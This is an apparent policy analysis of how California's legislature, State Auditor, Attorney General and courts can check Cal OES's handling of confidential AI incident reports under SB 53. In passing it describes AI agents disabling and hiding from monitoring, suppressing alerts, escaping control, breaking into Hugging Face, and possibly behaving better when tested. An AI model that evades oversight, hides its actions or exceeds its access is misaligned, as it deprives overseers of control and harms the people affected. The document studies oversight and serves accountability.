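The Assembly's August hearing on AI and cybersecurity shows how little privacy legislative hearings offer. Committee staff explained in a background paper, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), that AI was helping both defenders and attackers find weaknesses in software. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin opened the hearing by announcing that it was being streamed live and recorded, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*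 (2026). If an official had described a vulnerability from a confidential incident report at that hearing, attackers could have learned about it by watching.

One of the constitutional exceptions lets a committee meet privately to hear complaints or charges against a public officer or employee, so a committee could arguably close a meeting about whether a particular Cal OES official had ignored a warning. It couldn't easily use this exception for a routine briefing on what companies had reported. It would also have to give the public notice of the closed session and its purpose.

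The constitution also allows legislators from one party to meet privately as a caucus. Cal OES could perhaps brief the Democratic caucus in such a meeting, but this would exclude Republicans, who have the most political incentive to find fault with a Democratic governor's agency.

Members can still read a report individually and then question officials in public without revealing its contents, which would be awkward but useful. For example, a legislator who saw that a report arrived in June could ask the director when staff first opened it. Cal OES might reasonably worry about leaks, since SB 53 has no rules for how legislators should store a report and no specific penalty for a legislator who reveals one. Cal OES must consider such risks before sharing a report, so it has a respectable reason to refuse.

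### The annual report

Starting in 2027, Cal OES must report "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents to the Legislature and the governor each year. Legislators will not have to request the report or hold a closed meeting to discuss it. The public should be able to read it too, because SB 53's exemption from public records requests does not cover it.

The act is vague about when Cal OES must produce its first report. It requires the report "beginning" on 1 January 2027, whereas the Department of Technology must make its recommendations on the law's definitions "on or before" that date. Cal OES could argue that a report in December 2027 would be on time. The report must also cover incidents reviewed "since the preceding report", but the act doesn't state where the first one should start. The sensible reading is that it should go back to the start of 2026.

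The report covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The agency must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything that another law prohibits it from releasing. Cal OES decides what falls into these categories. Companies must explain the redactions in their published documents, but SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to explain what it leaves out, so a legislator may not be able to tell that something is missing.

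To see what could remain, suppose California has six large frontier developers and three of them each report one incident in 2026. The companies and events in this table are invented.

| What the company reports | What could identify it | What might survive anonymization |
|---|---|---|
| On 3 March, an unreleased model that writes Developer A's software disabled the company's monitoring and hid the change, in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk. | The date and the model's job, because A has publicly discussed using such a model | One case of deception, during internal use |
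| On 12 June, intruders altered the weights of Developer B's medical model, and two hospital patients were injured. | The hospital setting, because B is the only one of the six that sells to hospitals | One case of altered weights, with injuries |
| On 20 September, Developer C lost control of an agent that ran warehouse robots, and a worker was injured. | The date and the warehouse, because local news covered the accident | One case of loss of control, with an injury |

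Someone who knew only that one of the six companies had had an incident would have a one-in-six chance of guessing which. If the report mentioned a hospital and two of the companies sold to hospitals, the chance would rise to one in two. In this example only B sells to hospitals, so the word "hospital" would identify it.

Even the last column might reveal too much. Each kind of incident happened only once, so listing them separately hardly aggregates them. A journalist who knew about the warehouse accident could guess from the report that the company had lost control of its model. A cautious Cal OES could summarize the year in one sentence: "The agency reviewed three critical safety incidents, one of which involved internal use." It might add that two of the three caused injuries.

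Legislators would learn very little about the models from this, and nothing about the agency. Suppose that B reported the hospital incident on 20 June, and Cal OES staff opened the report in November and told nobody. The annual report could be the same as if they had read B's report the day it arrived and warned every hospital in California. If they never opened it, the total would fall from three to two, and the year would look safer.

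Most of the information legislators need to judge Cal OES would not identify anyone. The agency could publish how many reports it received, how long it took to review them and how many it passed on. SB 53 neither requires nor prohibits publishing these figures. A committee could also ask all six companies how many reports they filed and compare the total with the number Cal OES said it reviewed. In the example, three filings and two reviews would show that something had gone wrong. The comparison only works if every company answers truthfully, and a company might not want to admit in public that it filed a report.

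The real report for 2026 could contain even less than this example, because so few events count as critical safety incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Newsom ordered Cal OES and the Government Operations Agency to recommend ways to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including break-ins by AI agents like those in the news. Legislators could therefore hold a hearing on incidents covered in the press and later receive an official report that includes none of them.

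That would undermine one of the main reasons for the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. It treats how to sort incident information as one of the choices California has to make early, with effects that could last for years. Michael Chen, a co-author, now works at Cal OES, so the agency has at least one person who has studied these questions, but the evidence can't improve the Legislature's decisions if it stays at the agency.

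### The Legislative Analyst's Office

The Legislative Analyst's Office has advised the Legislature on budgets and policy since 1941. It is nonpartisan, and the Joint Legislative Budget Committee, which has members from both houses, appoints its head. State law directs the committee to find facts about the state's spending and the organization of its agencies, partly to make the agencies more efficient, and the office does much of this work. Examining whether Cal OES has enough suitable staff to handle AI reports would be part of the office's usual work.

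The office studies the governor's budget proposals, publishes its advice and testifies at budget hearings. It gets most of its information by reading budget documents and asking agencies questions. Agencies have a strong incentive to answer, since a bad review could cost them money. But the analyst can't issue a subpoena, compel testimony or search an agency's files. If Cal OES refused to answer, the analyst would have to ask legislators to use their own powers.

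SB 53 doesn't mention the analyst's office. Cal OES could arguably give the office an incident report, because the act allows reports to go to "the Legislature" and the office works for the Legislature. Sharing the internal-use summaries would be harder to justify. An analyst could claim a need to know their contents, but could study the agency's workload without reading them.

The office has examined emergency management before, and in 2022 it recommended closer legislative oversight of the administration's emergency spending powers. It is unclear whether the office has published anything on the money for SB 53. It doesn't comment on every proposal and could easily pass over such a small request.

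Even a short analysis would be useful. Suppose again that six large developers each file a summary every quarter, for a total of 24 a year. Two full-time employees work about 3,600 hours a year between them. If they spent half of that time running the reporting system and dealing with incidents, they would still have 75 hours for each summary, so Cal OES could hardly say it was too busy to read them. It might say its staff lacked the expertise to judge them, and the analyst could then ask what qualifications the two employees had and whether they could consult outside specialists.

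The analyst could fill some of the gaps in the annual report by publishing the number of filings and vacancies and the agency's account of how it reviews a summary, without naming any company. The analyst could also return to the subject with every new budget, while a legislative committee might lose interest after one hearing.

The analyst would not have an investigator's powers. If Cal OES said that its staff had read all 24 summaries, the analyst could ask for the access log but could not require the agency to provide it. The analyst could tell legislators that the agency had refused, or that its answer seemed implausible, but could not open the files to check.

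## Can the State Auditor inspect the files?

The State Auditor has a stronger claim to the AI files than a legislative committee does, because state law gives the Auditor's office direct access to agency records without a subpoena. The office is independent, examines state and local agencies, and publishes what it finds. But somebody first has to decide that a program is worth examining.

### The Auditor's powers

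According to the California State Auditor's *About Us*, the office is the only entity with full statutory access to the records of every public body in the state, and it is independent of the executive branch and legislative control. The California Government Code sets out the Auditor's powers, starting at section 8543. The governor appoints the Auditor to a four-year term from three candidates nominated by the Joint Legislative Audit Committee.

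The California Legislature's *Government Code Section 8545.2* (2023) gives the State Auditor access to "any and all books, accounts, reports, vouchers, correspondence files, and all other records" of a state agency. A confidentiality law can block the Auditor only if it "specifically refers to and precludes" this access, which is much like the federal rule for inspectors general. The section also applies to legal privileges, so Cal OES could not withhold files from the Auditor under the privilege for confidential official information, which it might raise against a committee's subpoena.

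The Auditor may also examine the records of companies that an agency regulates, but only as far as the agency's own staff can. SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to search a company's files, so the Auditor could read little beyond what companies had sent to Cal OES.

An official who refuses the Auditor access commits a misdemeanor. *AB562*, a 2017 California law, also sets a fine of up to $5,000 for anyone who, with intent to deceive or defraud, obstructs an audit required by statute or requested by the committee. Lawmakers passed it after the Auditor reported that the University of California president's office had interfered with confidential surveys of its campuses.

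Audit staff must follow the same secrecy rules as the agency's employees. Government Code section 8545.1 makes it a misdemeanor for them, or for contractors who help them, to disclose the details of restricted records. But section 8545 requires the office to keep the papers supporting an audit for at least three years after publication. If auditors copied the risk summaries, they would create a second set of sensitive documents that someone could steal. They could mostly avoid this by reading the summaries at Cal OES and taking notes on what staff did with them, rather than on their contents.

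### Does the need-to-know rule block an audit?

SB 53's need-to-know rule limits reports about internal use to certain "personnel". It does not mention the State Auditor or section 8545.2, so it does not specifically preclude an audit, and the Auditor's right of access should prevail.

Cal OES could also follow both laws at once. For purposes of access, section 8545.2 treats the Auditor's representatives as employees of the agency they are examining. They would so arguably count as "personnel", and they would need to see the summaries to check whether Cal OES had handled them properly. SB 53 also makes its duties cumulative with those under other laws, including the duty to open records to the Auditor.

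Cal OES could reply that SB 53 is newer and deals specifically with these reports, and courts often prefer a newer, more specific law to an older, general one. One Legislature also can't bind the next, so lawmakers in 2025 could have denied the Auditor access without using the wording that section 8545.2 calls for. But courts are reluctant to conclude that one law has repealed part of another without saying so, especially when an agency can obey both. No court decision or published legal opinion appears to settle the question, though the Auditor has a much stronger argument.

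A challenge could delay an audit for years even if it failed. In 2024, the committee approved an audit of Huntington Beach's legal settlement with an air show, and the city disputes the Auditor's authority to conduct it. The California State Auditor's *Reports Coming Soon* still listed that audit as on hold in November 2026. Cal OES would have weaker grounds to object than a city, because it is plainly a state agency.

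### How an audit begins

A legislator usually starts the process by writing to the Joint Legislative Audit Committee, which has seven members from each house. The Auditor's staff estimate how much work the audit would take. At a public hearing, the committee hears from the legislator, up to two witnesses, the Auditor and the agency, and then votes on the request.

The Joint Legislative Audit Committee can approve an audit even when the work involved is secret. In her *Request for an Audit of Fusion Centers in California* (2026), Senator Sabrina Cervantes asked for a review of the centers where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. Cal OES helps run the main state center with the Highway Patrol and the Department of Justice. The committee's *Roll Call/Voting Form* (2026) records a vote of nine to one in favor on 24 March. Johnson (2026) reported that the vote followed party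 lines. Assemblymember Carl DeMaio, the Republican who cast the only opposing vote, accused Cervantes of politicizing the state's audits, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Joint Legislative Audit Committee* (2026).

The committee sometimes rejects audit requests. In June it turned down DeMaio's proposal to audit San Diego's regional transportation agency, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Joint Legislative Audit Committee* (2026). Senator Christopher Cabaldon, the vice chair, objected that the agency already faced more than a dozen audits and that public records could answer DeMaio's questions. Those objections would not apply to the confidential AI files at Cal OES.

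The Legislature can also require an audit by law. A mandatory audit is likely to start sooner than one the committee requests, because the Auditor has a fixed budget and must schedule the committee's requests around work required by statute. When a bill proposed a mandatory audit of Cal OES's new 911 system, legislative staff predicted in *AB 1805* that the audit would take precedence over others the committee had approved.

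The Auditor can act without a request or a new mandate through its high-risk program, which covers agencies and statewide problems with a serious potential for waste, fraud or mismanagement. In December 2025, the Auditor named Cal OES and the Department of Water Resources in connection with the state's deteriorating water infrastructure. The Auditor could try to add the AI reports, but a two-person program would be an unusual choice, since other high-risk audits cover large programs such as unemployment insurance and Medi-Cal, the state's health program for people with low incomes.

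Nobody appears to have requested an audit of Cal OES's work under SB 53. Such an audit was not among the requests at the committee's March or June hearings, and as of 24 November 2026 it was not on the Auditor's list of current and pending audits.

### Reports from state employees

A state employee can also go directly to the Auditor under the California Whistleblower Protection Act, which lets employees report improper government activity in confidence and prohibits retaliation against them. The Act covers violations of law, as well as gross misconduct, incompetence and inefficiency. SB 53 has separate whistleblower rules for people who work for AI companies.

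If an analyst at Cal OES noticed that nobody was reading the incident reports, the analyst could tell the Auditor that the agency was breaking SB 53. Nobody has an express duty to read the internal-use summaries, so if those went unread, the analyst would have to argue that ignoring them was grossly incompetent or inefficient. In either case, the analyst could describe the neglect without revealing what any company had written.

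If the Auditor investigates and reports wrongdoing, the head of the agency must explain what the agency is doing about it. The California Legislature's *AB 539* (2009) set a 60-day deadline for the first response and required monthly updates until the agency has taken final action. This is faster than waiting for an ordinary audit. The California State Auditor's *Public Records Act Request* explains that the Auditor must keep investigation records confidential. But if only two people handle the AI files, their managers could probably guess who had complained.

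### Earlier audits of Cal OES

Past audits of Cal OES have mostly concerned disasters. The California State Auditor's *Governor's Office of Emergency Services* summarizes a July 2003 audit, which found that the agency needed to improve its oversight of emergency plans and that aging equipment and funding problems could hamper its emergency response. Cal OES had submitted a progress report by August 2004, but it is unclear whether it carried out all the recommendations.

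The clearest example of Cal OES responding to the Auditor's criticism began in 2013, when the Auditor designated emergency preparedness at Cal OES and the Department of Public Health as high-risk. California Healthline's *Audit* lists the reasons as funding issues, inadequate training, staff turnover and no overall strategy. The California State Auditor (2015) removed the designation two years later because both agencies had improved.

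A December 2019 audit, *California Is Not Adequately Prepared to Protect Its Most Vulnerable Residents From Natural Disasters* (California State Auditor, 2020), had less encouraging results. The Auditor examined how three counties planned to protect people with disabilities, older people and others who are especially vulnerable in a disaster. Courthouse News reported that the Auditor also criticized Cal OES for failing to give local governments guidance that state law required. An audit of the SB 53 program would similarly examine whether Cal OES had done what the Legislature told it to do.

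Legislators discussed the 2019 recommendations again at a March 2025 hearing with Cal OES and the Auditor, according to a CalMatters transcript. It is unclear how many of the recommendations Cal OES had carried out by then. The committee was still discussing them after more than five years, which suggests that publishing a problem doesn't guarantee it will be fixed promptly.

The Department of General Services has also audited Cal OES. Its *Audit of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services* (2023) checked compliance with state business management policies. Cal OES has its own auditors too, but they report to its two chief deputy directors, according to the agency's *2025 Leadership Accountability Report* (2025).

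None of these reviews focused on cybersecurity or confidential data, but two of the Auditor's newer projects will cover them. Cal OES scrapped its design for a new 911 system in late 2025 after spending more than $450 million. Josh Hoover and 20 other legislators asked in their *Request for Audit on Next Generation 911 (NG911) Transition* (2026), among other things, whether the replacement plan adequately addressed cybersecurity. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) recommended a pause and suggested that lawmakers consider an independent evaluation. The bill to require an audit stalled in June, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. Another law probably required one, because the Auditor's November list included the project among statutory audits that had not begun.

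The fusion center audit is a better model for an SB 53 audit. The California State Auditor's *California Fusion Centers* sets out a plan to examine how the centers screen people who want access, keep others out and respond to leaks. The plan repeatedly uses the phrase "to the extent possible", which is reasonable given the limits that Grant Parks, the State Auditor, described to the committee. He said that the centers might claim his staff lacked the necessary security clearances, and that he had no authority over federal intelligence data. He thought his office could do the work but that its lawyers would have to negotiate with the centers' lawyers. An SB 53 audit should be easier, because most of the AI files are secret only under state law.

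### What would an SB 53 audit involve?

Suppose a senator requests an audit of the SB 53 program in February 2027 and the committee approves it in March. Auditors begin in July and examine everything that arrived from January 2026 to June 2027. If six large developers each filed a summary every quarter, the auditors could check all 36, along with every incident report from a company. If the public had sent hundreds of reports, the auditors could examine a random sample of those.

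The findings in this table are invented.

| Question | Evidence | A finding that the Auditor could probably publish |
|---|---|---|
| Did the summaries arrive on time? | Each company's filing schedule and the dates on all 36 summaries | Two summaries arrived late, and Cal OES did not follow up |
| Did staff read them? | Access logs, staff notes and interviews | Staff never opened nine of the 36 summaries |
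| Did Cal OES review incident reports promptly and consider warning others? | Emails and memos about each report | Staff took an average of 50 days to review a report and did not record why they kept it within the agency |
| Could the wrong people open the files? | User accounts, compared with a list of authorized staff | Three former employees still had access, which Cal OES has since removed |
| Did the program have suitable staff? | Payroll records, job descriptions and résumés | One of the two positions was vacant for seven months |
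| Was the annual report accurate? | The incident files, compared with the published total | The report left out one incident because staff had not reviewed it |

The auditors would need to look beyond the access logs, which might count a 30-page summary as opened even if an employee had it open for only ten seconds. They could ask the employee what was in the summary and look for notes, questions to the company or a discussion with a supervisor.

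The auditors could detect missing summaries more easily than missing incident reports, because a company that skipped a quarter would leave an obvious gap. To find missing incident reports, they could compare the files with news coverage and the companies' public documents, but they couldn't search the companies' computers for unreported incidents.

After drafting the report, the Auditor would give Cal OES a chance to respond in writing. The Auditor would then send the finished report to the Little Hoover Commission, an independent state oversight body. Under Section 8546.1, the Auditor then has 24 hours to deliver it to the Legislature and the governor. The California Legislature requires the report to be made public once both have received it.

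Legislators would read the same report as everyone else. Because audit staff are bound by the same disclosure limits as Cal OES employees, they probably couldn't give the nine unread summaries to a committee. But the committee would have evidence of neglect that could justify a subpoena or conditions on the agency's budget. If publishing a security weakness would help someone break in, the Auditor could describe the problem generally and give Cal OES the details privately.

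Cal OES would normally report its progress on the Auditor's recommendations after 60 days, six months and a year. The Auditor could check those reports in a follow-up audit but could not force Cal OES to accept a recommendation.

The report might come out in the summer of 2028. The fusion center audit, on a similar schedule, was approved in March 2026 and is expected to be published in the summer of 2027. Some audits take longer to begin. In June, Parks expected to start all the audits approved in March by August, but his office's November list still showed the one on the Public Utilities Commission as pending. He had about 120 audit staff for the whole state and told the committee that his budget didn't allow him to hire more.

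Cost might also make legislators hesitate. The California State Auditor (2026) estimated that an audit of Orange County's board of education would take 4,198 hours and cost about $839,600, or $200 an hour. Parks described an audit of 2,700 hours as medium-sized. If the SB 53 audit took 1,500 hours, it would cost about $300,000 at the same rate, nearly half of the $618,000 a year the governor proposed for running the program. That is a lot to spend on checking two people's work, but the state would pay it only once, and an ignored warning could do much greater harm.

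### What would take AI expertise?

Ordinary auditors could answer all the questions in the table. They know how to compare dates, test access controls and find out whether a department has filled its positions. They would have more trouble judging whether a company's risk summary was sound, or whether Cal OES should have noticed that it wasn't.

Suppose a company writes that its internal coding model is unlikely to disable the company's monitoring because it never tried to in 200 tests. An auditor could find out whether Cal OES staff had read this claim and asked any questions about it. But an auditor would need to understand AI evaluations to ask whether the model could have recognized that it was being tested and behaved better as a result. Even an expert might need the test records to answer that question, and if Cal OES had only the company's summary, the Auditor would have only the summary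 too.

The Auditor can hire outside help. Parks' office contracted with the accounting firm KPMG for an audit of the state's late financial statements, and the bill on the 911 system would have authorized technical experts for the audit of that system (the California Legislature's *AB 1805*). An AI specialist on contract would face the same criminal penalty as the Auditor's staff for leaking a report. It might be harder to find a specialist who has no financial ties to the companies and does not hope to work for them later.

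The audit would check Cal OES, so the Auditor should not redo every company's risk assessment. An expert could read five summaries, list the questions a competent reader would have asked, and compare that list with what Cal OES did. If Cal OES staff had missed most of the important problems, the Auditor could report that without publishing the problems.

### Could audits replace an inspector general?

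For a program this small, a good audit every two or three years could provide much of what a permanent inspector general would. The Auditor already has access to the files and is independent of the governor's office. An audit could show whether Cal OES had a working system for reading reports, protecting them and deciding whom to warn.

An audit would be a poor way to catch a particular warning in time. In the example above, if Cal OES ignored a summary that arrived in April 2026, the public would not learn about it until the summer of 2028. By then the company might have replaced the model several times, or the model might have hurt someone. An inspector general who checked the access log every month could have noticed the problem in May 2026.

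A whistleblower could shorten the delay, but only if one of the few people who knew about the unread file reported it. The prospect of an audit might also encourage Cal OES to keep up with its reading, but that incentive is weak while no law requires an audit of the program and no legislator appears to have asked for one.

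## Can the Attorney General or the courts check the agency?

The Attorney General can open an investigation without waiting for a legislator to request one, and a judge can order a state agency to obey the law. The governor controls neither. But SB 53 directs the Attorney General's powers at AI companies, and judges can act only after somebody sues. Suing is difficult when most of the evidence is secret.

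### The Attorney General's powers under SB 53

Only the California Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. A penalty can reach $1 million per violation, depending on its seriousness. A company can face a penalty for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, breaking its own published framework, or making a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or compliance.

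SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents, but it would owe no penalty under SB 53 for hiding one. The Attorney General could perhaps sue it under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices, but the maximum penalty under that law is usually $2,500 per violation.

The penalty clause does not apply to Cal OES. The Attorney General could sue a company for sending its risk summary a month late, but SB 53 would give the Attorney General no grounds to sue if Cal OES then left the summary unread for a year.

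Safety employees at the companies can also report to the Attorney General. The Attorney General's annual summary of those reports must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, which in a small field could be nearly everything. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue themselves. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can order temporary relief, such as giving the employee their job back, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

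Employee reports could help the Attorney General check Cal OES indirectly. Suppose a safety researcher tells the Attorney General's office that her company reported to Cal OES in April that a model had disabled its monitoring. The office could then ask Cal OES when the report arrived and what staff had done about it. SB 53 does not require the office to ask, but without the researcher it would not have known about the report.

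The Attorney General has the same discretion as Cal OES to share incident reports. This could be a check on Cal OES, because the Attorney General could send legislators a report that Cal OES had decided not to share, but only if the Attorney General had a copy.

### The case against OpenAI

In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 September he announced a subpoena, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The subpoena was part of a wider inquiry into security incidents involving OpenAI's models, and his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) invited anyone who knew of similar incidents to come forward. Bonta had also said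 he was examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* described the case as the first filed by a state over the cyberattacks. He claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. He also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a whole community.

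OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta wants the court to order safer practices, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalize each of the two named defendants $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. Courts can also count violations by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total far larger.

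The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, and press accounts of the lawsuit mention neither an SB 53 claim nor any document that OpenAI filed with Cal OES. The lawsuit could still rely on a violation of SB 53, because a company that breaks another law in the course of business can also violate the Unfair Competition Law. It is unclear whether Attorney General Bonta makes that argument or uses any Cal OES filing.

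He may have had good reasons to build the case on older laws. He mainly wants court orders to change the company's practices, and SB 53 provides for penalties but does not mention such orders. It also excuses a misleading statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith, whereas a business can violate the Unfair Competition Law without intending to deceive anyone. And an attack that physically injured nobody may not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53.

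OpenAI has so far responded publicly through a spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also cited the company's stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court. No judge has ruled on any of the allegations.

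The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. Bonta's office said the company had not answered its "detailed questions" about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing CyberScoop, quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI responded to the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and told NPR it had briefed the office several times, according to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026).

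During this time, SB 53 required OpenAI to send Cal OES regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Some of the problems in the lawsuit involve risks of this kind. Bonta noted that OpenAI had reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also wrote that the full extent of the company's violations was unknown because OpenAI had not been transparent. Cal OES should therefore have had several confidential documents about OpenAI's risks when the Attorney General's office was complaining that it lacked such information.

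The two offices may still have cooperated. Bonta may have seen the summaries and found them too general to be useful, or he may have kept quiet about them because they are confidential. The public cannot tell whether either of these happened or whether nobody thought to ask Cal OES.

An earlier accusation against OpenAI did rest on SB 53. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its published framework required. OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework, and Bonta does not appear to have brought an SB 53 case over the release. The Midas Project could make the accusation because companies have to publish their frameworks. It could not have compared a confidential risk summary with what the company did, or checked whether Cal OES had done so.

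### Can the Attorney General sue an agency that is also a client?

The Attorney General is the state's chief lawyer. California law generally requires state agencies to use the Attorney General's office in court, although some agencies are allowed to hire their own lawyers. If a newspaper sued Cal OES for its records, the Attorney General's office would normally defend Cal OES.

This makes it hard for the same office to act against Cal OES. The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict in *People ex rel. Deukmejian v. Brown* (1981). Lawyers in Attorney General George Deukmejian's office had advised a state board about a challenge to a labor law, and Deukmejian then sued Governor Jerry Brown over the same law. The court held that an Attorney General may stop representing state clients but may not then oppose them in the same dispute.

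This ruling would be a serious obstacle to Bonta suing Cal OES over its handling of AI reports if his lawyers have advised the agency on how to handle them, but he would have more freedom otherwise. The state constitution gives the Attorney General a duty to see that the laws are "uniformly and adequately enforced", but it also makes the office's powers subject to the governor's. An Attorney General who thought Cal OES was breaking SB 53 would probably write to its director, and then perhaps to legislators, long before considering a lawsuit.

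The conflict could also affect cases against companies. If a company warns Cal OES about a dangerous medical model, nobody there reads the warning, and the model later injures patients, the Attorney General might want to argue that the company should have done more about an obvious danger. If the patients also sued the state, lawyers from the same office would have to explain why the danger had not been obvious to Cal OES. The office could reduce the conflict by assigning separate teams to the two cases, or Cal OES could do so by hiring outside lawyers, but the Attorney General would still have a reason not to draw attention to the unread warning.

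Californians elect the Attorney General separately from the governor, who cannot remove the winner. This gives the Attorney General a kind of independence that the head of Cal OES lacks. An Attorney General who embarrassed the governor's office over an ignored warning could keep the job and might win votes.

The Attorney General's independence has political limits. Newsom appointed Bonta in 2021 to replace Xavier Becerra, now the governor-elect, who had left for a federal job. Voters elected Bonta the following year. All three men are Democrats. Attorneys general often hope to become governor, so they have reasons to look tough on powerful companies but fewer reasons to attack an agency that their own party runs.

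### Does the Attorney General have a right to the files?

The Attorney General does not appear to have an automatic right to Cal OES's AI files. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to send copies to the Attorney General or to open its files on request. One clause lets the Attorney General pass on incident reports, which seems to imply that the office will have some. That would have made sense under the July 2025 version of the bill, which had companies report to the Attorney General directly.

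Cal OES may share an incident report with the Attorney General, since the Department of Justice is surely an "appropriate" state agency. Sharing would not open the report to the public, because the Public Records Act lets an agency give a confidential record to another agency that agrees to protect it and still withhold it from everyone else. To get the internal-use summaries, the Attorney General would have to rely on the need-to-know rule.

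If Cal OES refused to hand over records, the Attorney General would be in a weaker position than the State Auditor, who has an express right to them. State law lets department heads issue subpoenas when they investigate matters within their jurisdiction. Bonta can use this power to investigate companies, but it is less clear that he could use it against another state agency. In *People ex rel. Lockyer v. Superior Court* (2004), a California appeals court treated the Attorney General and other state agencies as separate for purposes of evidence. It held that an Attorney General who sues on behalf of the public does not automatically control the documents of agencies outside the case.

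The Attorney General's lawyers might see the files while defending Cal OES or giving it legal advice. But lawyers have to protect what clients tell them in confidence, so this would be a poor way to learn about neglect. A deputy who found 20 unopened summaries while preparing Cal OES's defense could urge the agency to read them, but could not simply hand the evidence to a colleague who wanted to sue Cal OES.

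The Attorney General and Cal OES will probably cooperate, because both work for the state and neither benefits from a public fight. The Attorney General also has a reason to want the files, since a late or misleading filing could lead to a $1 million penalty. An Attorney General who regularly asked for them would soon notice if Cal OES could not find one or had never opened it. This may be the best check the Attorney General can provide, but it depends on the Attorney General's interest and Cal OES's willingness to answer.

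### Suing for public records

Anyone can ask Cal OES for its records without giving a reason. The agency normally has ten days to decide whether it has records it must disclose, and it can extend the deadline in some circumstances. If it refuses, the requester can sue. The judge may read the disputed records privately before deciding, and Cal OES must pay the requester's legal fees if the requester wins.

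A lawsuit for the contents of an incident report or an internal-use summary would almost certainly fail, because SB 53 exempts both from public disclosure. A judge could read the document to confirm that it was what Cal OES claimed, but would not weigh the public's interest in reading it, because the Legislature has already decided that question.

Requests for records about the agency's own work are more likely to succeed. A journalist could ask for the log of when staff opened each file, the written procedure for reviewing incident reports, and the job descriptions of the staff who review them. SB 53 does not mention any of these records. Cal OES might argue that the log would reveal weaknesses in its computer security, or that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure. But the state constitution requires courts to read such exemptions narrowly, and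 agencies must release any parts of a record that they can reasonably separate from the confidential parts.

For example, a judge could read the full log and order Cal OES to release it with company names and file titles blacked out. The public would then learn that 24 summaries had arrived in a year and that staff had opened 17.

The main difficulty is that an agency usually does not have to create records for a requester, so if Cal OES kept no log, the journalist would get none. If the agency replied that it had no written procedure for reviewing the reports, that would still be newsworthy, though it would not show whether anybody had read them.

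AI companies can also sue to stop Cal OES from releasing records they consider confidential. In December 2025, xAI sued Bonta over another California disclosure law, which requires AI developers to reveal what data they use for training. xAI called the requirement a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Cal OES has some incentive to release too little, because releasing too much could lead to an expensive case against a well-funded company, while a journalist might give up after a refusal.

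### Which duties could a judge enforce?

A judge can issue a writ of mandate ordering a state agency to take an action that the law requires, but usually cannot use the writ to make officials exercise their judgment in a particular way. The person who asks for the writ must show that the agency has a clear, present duty and has failed to perform it.

The word "shall" in SB 53 is therefore important but not always sufficient, because a duty must also be definite enough for a judge to tell whether the agency has performed it.

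| What SB 53 provides | Could a judge enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Cal OES shall set up channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries | Yes, but Cal OES has already done this |
| Cal OES shall review incident reports from developers | Probably, if staff had not read a report after a long delay; a judge could not easily require a better review |
| Cal OES shall take all necessary precautions to protect reports on internal use | Perhaps, after an obvious failure such as leaving former employees with access |
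| Cal OES shall produce an annual report from 2027 | Yes, although the vague deadline could let Cal OES delay until late in the year |
| Cal OES shall revoke its approval of a federal reporting standard that no longer meets the act's conditions | Probably, but the judge would first have to decide whether the standard still met them |
| Cal OES may review incident reports from the public | No, unless it refused for an improper reason |
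| Cal OES may pass on incident reports | No, unless it refused for an improper reason |
| No provision on reading internal-use summaries | No |

A judge could thus order Cal OES to read an incident report, but probably could not make it warn anyone about the report's contents. A judge also could not easily order it to read the internal-use summaries, which are likely to be much more common. A lawyer could argue that the Legislature would not have required the summaries if it expected nobody to read them. This is a sensible argument about what lawmakers intended, but a weak basis for a writ.

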